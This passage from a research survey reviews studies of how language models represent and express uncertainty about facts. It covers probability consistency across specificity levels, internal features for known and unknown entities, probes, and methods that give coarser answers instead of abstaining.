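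A prompt can also impose the rule. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) have a model score a claim and its coarser versions together, and instruct it to give a claim at least as much confidence as any claim that implies it. Scores that follow the rule therefore partly reflect the model's ability to follow instructions.

The sum rule has had a more careful test. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, asked seven models for the probability of a claim X, the probability of each possible hidden cause z, and the probability of X given each cause, all in separate calls. For instance, a prompt might contain an inspection log for a machine that could have any of three faults. The answers should satisfy

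P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X | z)

The rule for birthplaces is a special case of the formula. If X is "born in Germany" and each z is a city, P(X | z) is 1 for Ulm and 0 for Vienna, so the formula adds up the probabilities of the German cities.

The direct answer differed from the sum by an average of only 1.5 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The other five models were less consistent. Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to separate noise from stable disagreement. Neither Matta and colleagues' test nor the forecasting test did this for monotonicity. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap on his scale, but GLM's gaps mostly changed with the wording, while a good part of Gemini's persisted. Averaging over more samples would therefore help GLM more.

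Within every model, larger gaps tended to accompany larger errors, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.62. Some correlation is inevitable, since two estimates that disagree can't both be right. Still, a mismatch between levels could be used to flag an unreliable answer even when the correct answer is unknown.

These results show that the best models can reason consistently from the same evidence in separate conversations, but not that their confidence in what they remember is consistent. The prompts contained all the evidence, and Potash replaced the names in real claims with invented ones so that memory would not help. When a model is simply asked where a physicist was born, the prompt contains no such evidence. The results could also differ from the forecasting results because Potash tested newer models.

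### Specific descriptions and a famous puzzle

Psychologists have long studied a version of monotonicity in which the specific claim adds a detail. An accountant who belongs to an activist group is still an accountant, so the longer description can't be more probable, but people often judge that it is, an error called the conjunction fallacy. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024), Zhu and Griffiths reported that language models' judgments often deviated from the rules of probability in ways similar to people's.

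More recent models do well on the standard form of the problem. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Gemini Flash 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 made no such errors on 50 English items, while Claude Haiku 4.5 had an error rate of 5% and Mistral Large 10%.

However, models may have learned the puzzle rather than the rule. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested Jev, a decision-making model, on an original and an edited version of the problem, 500 times each. Jev was right every time on the original and wrong every time on the edited version. Reversing the order of the options never changed its choice. This result covers only one problem and one model, but it shows why a test of parent and child claims should use many ordinary facts instead of well-known examples.

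### A direct comparison of city and country

A better test would compare a model's direct confidence in a country with the share of its city answers that fall in that country. Researchers could ask for a person's city of birth 200 times and the country 200 times, in separate conversations at a temperature of 1. If 85% of the answers to each question pointed to Germany, the standard error of the difference would be about 4 percentage points, small enough to tell 85% from 45% but not from 80%. Asking the country question in several wordings would show how much of any difference comes from the phrasing.

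The most useful cases are people for whom the model's sampled birthplaces conflict but are mostly in one country. If its direct confidence in that country is consistently lower than the summed probabilities of the cities there, doubt about the city is lowering its confidence in the country more than it should. If its answers are instead split between Ulm and Vienna, which are in different countries, low confidence in the country is justified and isn't evidence of this effect.

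The same comparison would work one level up, with countries and continents. It could use, for example, the cities that Sakata and colleagues filtered out. Researchers should record refusals as a separate answer at each level, because a model that refuses to name the country but names the continent shows the kind of partial knowledge the test is meant to find.

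## Internal signals of not knowing

The confidence measurements described so far use a model's outputs. Researchers also look for signs of ignorance in hidden states, often before the model starts its answer. Such a sign could indicate that the model has never read about an entity, such as a certain physicist, or that it doesn't know a single fact, such as the physicist's birthplace. It could also indicate how specific the model's knowledge is, for example that it knows the country where the physicist was born but not the city. Most of the evidence is about entities and single facts.

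### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) looked for SAE features that separate entities a model knows from entities it doesn't. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had Gemma 2 2B and 9B complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

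They then examined the hidden state at the last token of each name. A feature's score was the share of known entities on which it fired minus the share of unknown ones, or the reverse for features that mark unknown entities. To find general features, they ranked each feature by its lowest score on any of the four entity types and picked the highest-ranked ones. In Gemma 2 2B, the best "known" feature fired on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". The best "unknown" feature fired on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

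These features affect whether the model answers. Adding the "unknown" vector to the hidden states of Gemma's chat version raised refusals to nearly 100% on questions about unknown entities, and made the model refuse to say where LeBron James was born. Removing the vector's direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Adding the "known" vector reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it once led the model to give a birth date for Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden states, so the model may not behave this way in ordinary use.

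Part of the effect works through attention. When Gemma recalls a fact, certain attention heads in later layers copy attributes from the entity's last token to the end of the prompt. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones, and adding the "unknown" vector reduced their attention even to known names. The signal therefore seems to interfere with the retrieval of facts as well as trigger an apology.

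### A refusal that known names switch off

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a related mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, described in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built a more interpretable copy of the model with 30 million features, traced which features led to an answer, and tested the result by changing those features in the original model.

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku apologised and said it could find no record of him. A group of "can't answer" features promoted this response. Features that respond to almost any user's question activate the group, so refusal appears to be the default. The name Michael Jordan activates features for known entities and known answers, which suppress the refusal. Strengthening the known-entity features for Batkin made Haiku name an apparently random sport. Weakening the known-answer features for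 Jordan sometimes led it to give replies such as "Hypothetical".

The same mechanism may explain some wrong answers. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he didn't write. Several known-entity features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressing them enough made Haiku refuse to answer. Haiku apparently recognised the name and then guessed the title. The guess was right at a more general level, because Karpathy works on deep learning.

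Lindsey and colleagues warn that they picked such cases because their method worked on them, and that it gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. Some interventions also failed. For example, activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make Haiku refuse to answer the question about Jordan.

### One signal for every level

If a model answers only when its familiarity with an entity exceeds a threshold, it can answer specific questions it will probably get wrong or refuse general ones it would probably get right. Suppose its familiarity with a physicist is 0.6 on some scale, and its best guess would be right 40% of the time for the city of birth and 85% of the time for the country. With a threshold of 0.5, the model answers both questions and usually gets the city wrong. With a threshold of 0.7, it refuses both, even though its guess at the country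 would probably be right. No threshold makes it answer only the country question.

A lower threshold for questions about countries would help on average. But it would treat two equally familiar people the same, even if the model is uncertain between Ulm and Munich, both in Germany, for one person and between Ulm and Vienna, which are in different countries, for the other.

Ferrando and colleagues' sentences also put the name before the words that specify the attribute. The model processes text from left to right, so its hidden state at "12 Angry Men" is the same whether the next words are about the director or the year. That state could contain a separate signal for each attribute, but a single "unknown" feature cannot depend on words that come later.

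Their experiment also can't show whether the "unknown" feature fires when a model has only general knowledge. They checked the model's answers by matching text against the correct ones, so a wrong city in the right country would normally count as wrong. The model may therefore know the country of some "unknown" entities. They also discarded entities with exactly one correct attribute, which would have been useful for studying partial knowledge, and they didn't report whether steering suppresses a person's country as readily as the city.

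*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) shows that a model's familiarity with a name can be a poor guide to its accuracy. The study asked four Polish models, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, about famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Linear probes separated famous from invented names almost perfectly at every model size, with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. (AUROC is the probability that a random case of one kind scores higher than a random case of the other, so 0.5 is guessing.) But under strict grading, the models gave consistently correct descriptions of 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the 42 famous athletes, from the smallest model to the largest.

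When the smaller models failed, they mostly identified the person correctly but invented specific achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. The signal that a name was familiar did not reveal these errors. Among the famous athletes, it was much harder to tell correct answers from wrong ones. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.93, but results varied so much between models and grading thresholds that Brzezinka treats this figure as suggestive.

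### Signals that do not stop the answer

A signal of ignorance can be easy to read from a hidden state and still have little effect on the answer. In Brzezinka's study, the models gave only two refusals in 2,520 responses about athletes, although two thirds of the athletes were obscure or invented.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a direction that perfectly separates invented entities from real ones but makes refusal less likely. For a question about the capital of "Norlandia", the hidden state at layer 25 mostly favoured "Nor", the start of the invented name. The part of the state that detected the invented name was much smaller, and it lowered the scores of words that begin a refusal. Ferrando and colleagues, by contrast, produced refusals by adding the "unknown" vector. A direction that detects unknown names therefore doesn't always control how the model responds to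 them.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured the choice between answering and abstaining directly. Just before the model writes its first token, they calculate

Δ = z(best token that begins an answer) − z(best token that begins an abstention)

where z is the model's score for a token. A positive Δ means that the model leans towards answering, and the sign matched its actual behaviour 97.6% of the time. Across ten models and three datasets, Δ distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81. However, it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable ones.

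Nguyen and colleagues trace these errors to a small set of attention heads and other components, typically about 5% of the total. Components in earlier layers push the model towards answering, and later ones counteract this too weakly. A small classifier using these components' activations made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often than the model did.

Their questions were unanswerable either because nobody knows the answer or because the text lacked the necessary information, so the results may not apply to facts that a model has forgotten or never learned. The measure also has only two outcomes. "Ulm" and "Germany" both count as answers, so Δ can't show whether the model would name only the country.

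### Probes for knowing an answer

Researchers look for a signal about a single fact by training probes to predict whether the model will answer a particular question correctly. Teplica, Liu and colleagues (*SCIURus*, 2025) had each model answer every question 32 times and recorded the share of correct answers. They trained a linear probe to predict that share from the hidden state at the end of the question. If a model answered a question correctly 47% of the time, the probe should output 0.47.

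Teplica and colleagues also used causal tracing to find where this confidence comes from. They removed the name from the input, then restored saved hidden states. The states that brought back the right answer were mostly the same ones that brought back the probe's confidence. They conclude that the answer and the confidence come from the same parts of the network, at least when the task is recalling facts.

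If so, the model's confidence about the country should be separate from its confidence about the city, because recalling each answer is a different computation. But some overlap is unavoidable, since the probe reads the last layer, which depends on everything the model did to recall the answer. The analysis also left out cases where the model was confidently wrong, such as its answer about which instrument Terence Blanchard plays.

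Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature of this kind. It activates just before the answer, more strongly when the answer will be wrong, and separates wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it activates on phrases such as "for reasons unknown". Probes can also be more accurate than the confidence a model states. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), probes nearly halved the gap between confidence and accuracy on factual recall.

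A probe can do well without measuring what the model knows, though. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) points out that some kinds of question are harder than others. Llama 3 8B got 55% of questions right when the answer was an entity but 40% when it was a number, so a probe could gain accuracy by recognising the type of question. If a model is weak on history but knows a lot about Abraham Lincoln, such a probe would wrongly predict that the model can't answer questions about him.

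This shortcut is a particular problem when comparing levels of generality, because countries are easier to get right than cities. A probe trained on both kinds of question could give higher scores to all questions about countries and appear to have found separate confidence at each level. To rule this out, the probe's scores on country questions alone must distinguish people whose country the model knows from people whose country it doesn't.

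### Several directions for uncertainty

Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, tested whether a model has a single signal for all its uncertainty. They trained a separate probe to predict correctness on each of 16 datasets, covering general facts, common sense, science, mathematics and programming. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes' directions were nearly at right angles to each other. A probe that worked well on one dataset often did little better than guessing on others, although probes transferred somewhat among fact-lookup datasets and among mathematics datasets. Probes transferred better in instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests.

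Right angles between the probes' directions are, on their own, weak evidence that the model has separate kinds of uncertainty. In a space with many dimensions, many directions may predict correctness about equally well, so two probes could learn unrelated directions even if the model had only one kind of uncertainty. The probes' failure to transfer between datasets is better evidence, but it was measured by accuracy, which depends on each probe's cutoff. A cutoff that suits a dataset where the model is usually right may fail on one where it is usually wrong, even if the probe still ranks the answers well.

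If models have several uncertainty signals, some could in principle correspond to levels of generality. However, Cohen and colleagues' datasets separate uncertainty by subject and type of task. One of the datasets, Yona and colleagues' GRANOLA-EQ, has answers at several levels of detail, but each question got a single right-or-wrong label. The probe predicted that label with 76% accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B, but it can't show whether the model was unsure only of the details or of the general answer too.

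### Knowledge that does not reach the output

A model may also store a specific fact but never give it in an answer. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David et al., 2025) defines knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs of right and wrong answers in which the right answer gets the higher score. It compares scores based on the model's output probabilities with those of a linear probe that reads the hidden state for a question and a proposed answer together.

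They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Averaged across three models, the probe's knowledge scores were 40% higher than those of the best output-based method. The gap was 57% for Gemma 2 9B but only 14% for Llama 3 8B. The training and test questions shared no subjects or answers, so the probe couldn't have learned the facts itself.

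In one example, Gemma had to name the maker of the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The scores were:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | True-or-false confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
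| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The probability of writing each answer ranks the right answer higher in three pairs, the true-or-false score in five, and the probe in all eight, even though the right answer "Volvo Buses" never appeared in the 1,000 samples. In 9% of all the questions, the probe likewise ranked the right answer above every wrong one although the model never produced the right answer.

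A model may have a specific fact even when its samples conflict. If 20 sampled answers name different cities as a person's birthplace, the hidden states may still favour the right one. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) similarly reports that models can recognise some answers they can't recall, and compares this to people's feeling that they would know an answer if they saw it.

The Volvo example also shows that a probe can rank answers well without having coherent confidence in them. A bus made by Volvo Buses is made by Volvo, so "Volvo" should be at least as probable as "Volvo Buses". Yet the probe gives 0.465 to "Volvo Buses" and only 0.080 to "Volvo". This is only one case, and the probe was trained to separate right answers from wrong ones, not to compare answers at different levels of specificity. The low score may mean only that "Volvo" is a less complete answer. Gekhman and colleagues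 left checking related facts to future work.

### Errors that look like recall

Other results suggest that a hidden state reflects how a model reached its answer more than whether the answer is true. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give the example of a model answering that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. This wrong answer draws on a real association between Obama and the city, whereas a guess that an unfamiliar person was born in Portland has no such basis.

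To separate the two kinds of error, they blocked attention from the later tokens to the subject's name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error associated, and otherwise unassociated. Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. They then tested how well several signals could distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. The AUROC values were:

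| Signal | Llama: associated | Llama: unassociated | Mistral: associated | Mistral: unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

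The method in the last row uses only the subject's popularity and nothing from inside the model, yet it detects unassociated errors almost as well as the probes do. Much of what the probes detect may therefore be the subject's obscurity. Associated errors mostly concern popular subjects, so this signal fails to detect them.

Training a model to refuse had the same limits. After training on unassociated errors, Llama refused 82% of new questions that led to such errors, but only 28% of questions that led to associated errors. It also refused 29.5% of questions it had answered correctly. Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for questions that led to associated errors only to 33%.

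Some of the contrast comes from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. They selected associated errors for depending on the name as strongly as correct answers do, and they acknowledge that this partly explains the similar attention patterns. But associated errors also overlapped with correct answers on other measures, such as the hidden states at the last token.

The probes had different tasks, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with those of Gekhman and colleagues. Cheang and colleagues' probes use the model's state before it has written an answer and compare different questions. Gekhman and colleagues' probe is given a proposed answer and compares it with others to the same question. A model could recognise "Honolulu" as Obama's birthplace when shown it, even if its state beforehand doesn't indicate that it is about to write "Chicago".

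In the Obama example, Chicago is the wrong city but is in the right country. Associated errors may often fall in the right country, because the places connected with a person tend to be near each other. If so, a signal of successful recall would be misleading about the city but right about the country. Counting how often each kind of error in Cheang and colleagues' data falls in the correct country could test this.

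### Reading confidence at two levels

No published study seems to have measured confidence from a model's hidden states at two or more levels of specificity for the same fact. The closest work, by Ellinger and Groh, uses outputs. Besides counting sampled answers, they test whether a model recognises the correct answer at each level. For a book's author, the levels might be the author's name, "Scottish novelist" and "novelist". A level passes if the model gives the correct answer a higher average token probability than each of 20 wrong answers at the same level. They then use the most specific level that passes along with every coarser level. This rule is sensible for choosing an answer, but it hides cases in which a model recognises the specific answer but not the general one.

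Researchers could sample a model's answers repeatedly on prompts such as "Fiona Lewis was born in the city of" and "Fiona Lewis was born in the country of", and measure how often it gets the city and the country right. They could then train one probe on the model's hidden states to predict the share of correct answers for the city and another to predict it for the country, and test both on people not used in training.

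The most informative test would use people whose city the model almost never gets right. The model will get the country right for only some of them. If the two groups are equally well known, a general familiarity signal should score them about the same. If the country probe separates them, the hidden states contain information about the country that doesn't depend on the model being able to name the city. Success at the last token of the person's name would be especially strong evidence, because the hidden state there is the same for both prompts.

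The comparison would have to match people by popularity and by the apparent origin of their names, since a model can guess the country from a name alone. It would include only questions about countries, so a probe could not succeed just by learning that country questions are easier than city questions.

Steering could then show whether the model uses one signal for both levels. For people the model knows well, researchers could add Ferrando and colleagues' "unknown" vector at gradually increasing strengths, and record when the model stops naming the city and when it stops naming the country. The two answers would need similar probabilities at the start, because the model might keep giving a more probable answer under stronger steering for that reason alone. If the model stops giving both answers at the same strength, the vector acts on the person as a whole, but if it consistently stops naming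 the city first, the vector's effect depends on the level of generality.

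## Giving a less specific answer instead of abstaining

When a model's sampled answers name Ulm, Munich, Stuttgart and Vienna, "Germany" may be a better answer than either "Ulm" or "I don't know". A less specific answer is right more often but tells the reader less. Several groups have built systems that choose such answers and have measured this loss of information.

### Abstention as the vaguest answer

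Engineers often limit errors with selective prediction, in which a system answers only if its confidence is above a threshold θ. The system's risk is the share of its answers that are wrong, and its coverage is the share of questions it answers. Raising θ usually lowers both.

Coarsening fits this scheme if abstention counts as the most general answer. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) uses the idea from philosophy that a claim rules out some of the ways the world could be. "Ulm" rules out more than "Germany", and abstention rules out nothing. Goren and colleagues likewise end every list of coarser claims with an empty one. Their system chooses the most specific version whose confidence is above the threshold θ.

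For the physicist whose birthplace a model gave 20 times, the list would be:

| Answer | Share of samples that fit |
|---|---|
| Ulm | 0.40 |
| Baden-Württemberg | 0.55 |
| Germany | 0.85 |
| Europe | 1.00 |
| No answer | – |

With θ at 0.5 the system answers "Baden-Württemberg", and with θ at 0.8 it answers "Germany". Ordinary selective prediction abstains at both thresholds because its only candidate answer is "Ulm". If the rival cities were Vienna, Zurich and Prague, the system would go straight from "Ulm" to "Europe" at either threshold.

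Coverage then needs a new definition, because "Germany" is neither a full answer nor an abstention. Each group uses its own measure of how much information an answer keeps. The threshold also needs a justification, since a confidence of 0.85 doesn't guarantee that the answer is right 85% of the time.

### A guaranteed error rate

Jiang and colleagues choose the threshold from questions with known answers. Their system first produces a series of increasingly vague answers to each question:

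1. Llama 3 8B answers the question 100 times.
2. A language model lists the distinct answers, and the system counts the samples that match each one.
3. Starting with the most common answer, the system adds the answers most similar to those already chosen. This gives a series of nested sets that cover more and more of the samples.
4. For each set, OpenAI's GPT-4o writes a claim that should fit every answer in the set and none outside it.

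The third step adds answers to the set in order of their similarity to the most common answer, rather than their frequency. If the most common answer to "When did Brexit happen?" is 2020, then 2019 joins the set before 2016, even if 2016 appears in more samples. It was hard to write a short description that distinguished sets built by frequency from the remaining answers.

In the fourth step, GPT-4o has to describe the samples without correcting them. It tended to ignore the false answers, so the prompt presents each set of samples as the beliefs of a person who may be wrong. For the birthplace of the performer Pepi Litman, "Kiev" became "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine", which was still wrong. GPT-4o made up that category to fit the samples rather than taking it from a standard taxonomy.

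Let λ be the number of samples, out of 100, that a set must cover, and let R(λ) be the error rate of the resulting claims. For each λ, the team tests the hypothesis that R(λ) is above a chosen limit ε, and keeps the values for which the calibration questions reject it. The result is a λ that satisfies

P(R(λ) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α

where the probability is over the choice of calibration questions. With ε = 0.3 and α = 0.1, at most one calibration in ten would produce a threshold whose true error rate is above 30%.

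The team uses a procedure called learn-then-test, which, unlike simpler methods of this type, doesn't assume that the error rate can only fall as λ rises. That assumption might not hold here because GPT-4o's description of a larger set of answers may not follow from its description of a smaller one, even though the sets are nested.

The guarantee is an average over questions like those in the calibration set, so it doesn't apply to any single answer. It also depends on what the grader accepts. Here the grader is a language model instructed to accept "Something" when the right answer is "Lion", and "Somebody wrote it" for the author of *The Great Gatsby*. With such a grader, a system can reach almost any accuracy by giving vague enough answers.

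On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4, accuracy rose with λ and stayed close to the guaranteed minimum. The guarantee also held on 4,289 questions that people typed into Google. Jiang and colleagues report that their small model became more accurate than GPT-4o on SimpleQA, but the 38.2% they cite for GPT-4o comes from the benchmark's original grading, which gave no credit for vague answers.

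### Rewriting a biography claim by claim

A biography can contain dozens of claims, some much more certain than others. Selective Abstraction, the method of Goren and colleagues, therefore treats each claim separately. One model carries out all four stages:

1. Generation: it writes a full answer.
2. Atomisation: it splits the answer into short claims, each with one fact about one entity.
3. Abstraction: it gives each claim a confidence from 0 to 100. For every claim below the threshold, it writes a list of coarser versions, scores them and keeps the most specific one above the threshold. If none is high enough, it drops the claim.
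4. Reconstruction: it turns the remaining claims into a readable text.

In the prompt's example, "born in Warsaw, Poland" becomes "born in Poland" and then "born in Europe". The researchers checked 582 such steps by hand, and in 96.2% of them the new claim was less specific and followed from the one before.

OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b wrote one test biography about the film director George Cukor. The first draft gave his birth as 4 August 1899 in St. Paul, Minnesota. A threshold of 75 changed this to the 1890s in St. Paul, and a threshold of 98 left only the 1890s. Cukor was born in New York in July 1899, so only the last version is correct. Across the whole biography, the share of wrong claims fell from 70% in the first draft to 38% at a threshold of 75 and 17% at 98, while the share of information that remained fell to 68% and then 18%.

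To measure information, Goren and colleagues ask how far a claim narrows down the possible subjects:

I(c) = 1 − log |E_c| / log |E|

Here |E| is the number of entities of the same type, and |E_c| is the number for which the claim would be true. Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 1 − log 20,313 / log 12,352,844, or 0.39, and "born in England" scores 0.28. Replacing London with England keeps about 70% of the claim's information, whereas deleting the claim keeps none. Coverage is the total information in the new text divided by the total in the original.

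This measures rarity rather than value to the reader. An exact birthday narrows down the possible people far more than a profession does, but most readers of a biography would rather know the profession. The counts also depend on what Wikidata records. In a check of 500 claims, scores based on the counts differed by an average of 0.135 from scores based on an AI agent's web research.

### Why the original claim anchors the scores

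When the model scores less specific versions of a claim, the prompt includes the model's confidence in the original claim and an instruction to start from there. Goren and colleagues want the scores to change only because the claim has become less specific, not because the model has reassessed the fact. They also argue that a shared starting point makes the scores of different claims more comparable, so a single threshold works for all of them.

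This makes sense for choosing an answer, but it may hide what the model knows separately about the more general answer. Suppose a model is 40% sure of Ulm but would be 98% sure of Germany if asked in a new conversation. A prompt that starts from the 40% might lower its confidence in Germany to 70%. With a threshold of 90%, the model would then answer "Europe" instead of "Germany". Scoring each version in a separate conversation would show how often this happens, although a general claim might then get a lower score than a specific claim that implies it.

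### Coarsening against deletion

Goren and colleagues compared their method with simply deleting doubtful claims. They used 183 requests for biographies and 76 questions from LongFact, a benchmark that asks for long answers on many subjects. For each method they plotted risk against coverage at every threshold and measured the area under the curve. A smaller area means fewer errors for the same amount of information. The areas, multiplied by 100, were:

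| Model | Biographies: deleting | Biographies: coarsening | LongFact: deleting | LongFact: coarsening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.6 | 7.5 | 14.0 | 12.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.4 | 44.6 | 36.4 | 29.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 71.0 | 59.0 | 32.4 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3 30B | 47.0 | 40.3 | 15.8 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 45.9 | 41.1 | 30.3 | 27.3 |

Coarsening did better in all ten comparisons, by an average of 21% on biographies and 13% on LongFact. It beat another baseline, in which the model freely rewrote each doubtful claim without a list of versions, by only 7% and 8% respectively.

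The advantage over deletion remains when token probabilities replace the model's stated confidence. For gpt-oss-120b on biographies, the area was then 27% smaller than with deletion, almost the same gain as before. Stated confidence gave better results overall. It ranked a correct claim above an incorrect one 74% of the time, compared with 69% for the best score based on token probabilities.

However, part of the gain may come from measuring risk as the share of claims that are false. For example, a text might make five doubtful claims and five confident ones, one of which is false. Deleting the doubtful claims leaves one error in five, a risk of 20%. Replacing them with vague but true claims leaves one error in ten, a risk of 10%. The reader sees the same false statement in both texts. Comparing the number of false claims instead would avoid this problem.

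Prompting the models to be cautious worked much less well than applying a threshold to explicit scores. When the two gpt-oss models were told to include only information they were at least 10%, 50% or 90% sure of, the three thresholds gave nearly the same results. Jiang and colleagues had a similar problem with Llama, which tended to replace names with "someone" or "something" regardless of the confidence level they requested.

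Like Jiang and colleagues, Goren and colleagues set the threshold from a target error rate. For each claim in a calibration set, they find the lowest threshold at which the chosen version is correct. To allow a 20% error rate, they use the threshold that is high enough for about 80% of the claims. Actual error rates were close to the targets on average. But the proof assumes that the claims are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. Claims from the same biography probably tend to be right or wrong together, so a thousand claims from 20 biographies would be weaker evidence than a thousand unrelated ones.

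### Claims that go beyond the evidence

Agents that search for documents and use tools can compare a claim with what they have found, without relying on the model's confidence. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for such agents. For each claim, a separate scorer estimates how well the evidence supports the original and one less specific version. The system keeps the original if its score passes one threshold, uses the less specific version if that version's score passes another, and otherwise omits the claim.

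The team chose both thresholds on calibration data. They kept the pairs for which they could be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of the published claims lacked support, then took the one with the highest utility. They note that this is not a full statistical guarantee, because they used the same data to choose and check the thresholds.

Their utility measure gives 1 point for a supported original claim, 0.6 for a supported coarser one, 0 for an omission and −1 for any unsupported claim. GPT-5.4's answers to 2,280 LongFact prompts contained 11,705 claims, with these average scores:

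| Policy | Utility per claim |
|---|---|
| Keep everything | 0.846 |
| Accept or reject whole answers | 0.607 |
| Delete doubtful claims | 0.902 |
| Coarsen, with fixed thresholds | 0.852 |
| Coarsen, with calibrated thresholds | 0.913 |
| Coarsen, knowing which claims have support | 0.936 |

Rejecting whole answers discards far too much, but deleting individual claims achieves more than four fifths of the gain from calibrated coarsening. Judging from the reported totals, the calibrated system coarsened only about 260 claims and omitted 620. Even the ideal policy in the last row could coarsen only about 250 of the roughly 900 unsupported claims, because the evidence did not support coarser versions of the others either. One coarser version per claim may be too few, since Goren and colleagues' models wrote about four on average.

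Huang and colleagues' system also reveals very little about what the model knows. If GPT-5.4 is sure of a date that the documents do not mention, the system will still make it less specific or omit it.

### Training a model to choose the level

These systems revise an answer after the model has written it. Ellinger and Groh instead trained four models to choose the right level of specificity as they write. The largest was Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, followed by Qwen3.5 with 9 billion, Ministral 3 with 3 billion and LFM2.5 with 1.2 billion.

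Most of the training questions were about when and where prominent people were born and died. The target answer was the most specific one that at least 16 of the model's 20 samples supported, whether or not it was true. If the samples had too little in common, the target was "I don't know". A much smaller set of targets came from the test of whether, at each level of detail, the model recognises a correct answer among 20 wrong ones.

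One test question asked when the film director David Lean died. He died on 16 April 1991. Gemma originally answered 20 April 1991, but after training it answered April 1991, which is correct. All 20 of the original model's samples had agreed on the month.

When Ellinger and Groh trained LFM on single answers at their original level of detail, it did slightly worse than before, so the improvement did not come merely from training a model on its own answers.

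To score answers, they measure how much each level reduces the uncertainty:

G(level) = log(U_prior / U_level) / log(U_prior / U_finest)

For dates, the scoring starts from 1,000 years of uncertainty, or 365,000 days. Naming the right year narrows this by a factor of 1,000, so it scores log 1,000 / log 365,000, or 0.54. A correct century scores 0.18, a month 0.73 and a full date 1. For places, the score depends on how many cities remain possible, which gives 0.18 for a continent, 0.51 for a country, 0.80 for a region and 1 for a city. A wrong answer at any level scores −1, and no answer scores 0.

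An answer with probability p of being right has an expected utility of pG − (1 − p), so it beats abstention only if p is above 1/(1 + G). This threshold is 50% for a full date, 65% for a year and 85% for a century. For the physicist, "Ulm" has an expected utility of −0.20, "Baden-Württemberg" −0.01, "Germany" 0.28 and "Europe" 0.18, so "Germany" is the best choice.

The table compares the trained models with the original ones, with DRAG, which merges 20 sampled answers, and with a program that cuts all of a model's answers down to one fixed level. Ellinger and Groh chose that level afterwards to get the highest possible score on the test questions. The figures are average utilities multiplied by 100:

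| Model and questions | Original | Best fixed level | DRAG | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM, dates | −73.5 | 3.4 | −35.8 | 3.5 |
| Ministral, dates | −23.8 | 15.0 | −32.6 | 29.6 |
| Qwen, dates | 20.0 | 29.3 | 36.1 | 37.5 |
| Gemma, dates | −2.6 | 29.9 | 20.0 | 15.5 |
| LFM, places | −34.1 | −7.8 | −34.7 | 9.5 |
| Ministral, places | −12.0 | −4.0 | 16.6 | 4.8 |
| Qwen, places | −19.3 | −7.8 | 18.0 | 12.5 |
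| Gemma, places | 19.2 | 19.2 | 19.7 | 16.5 |

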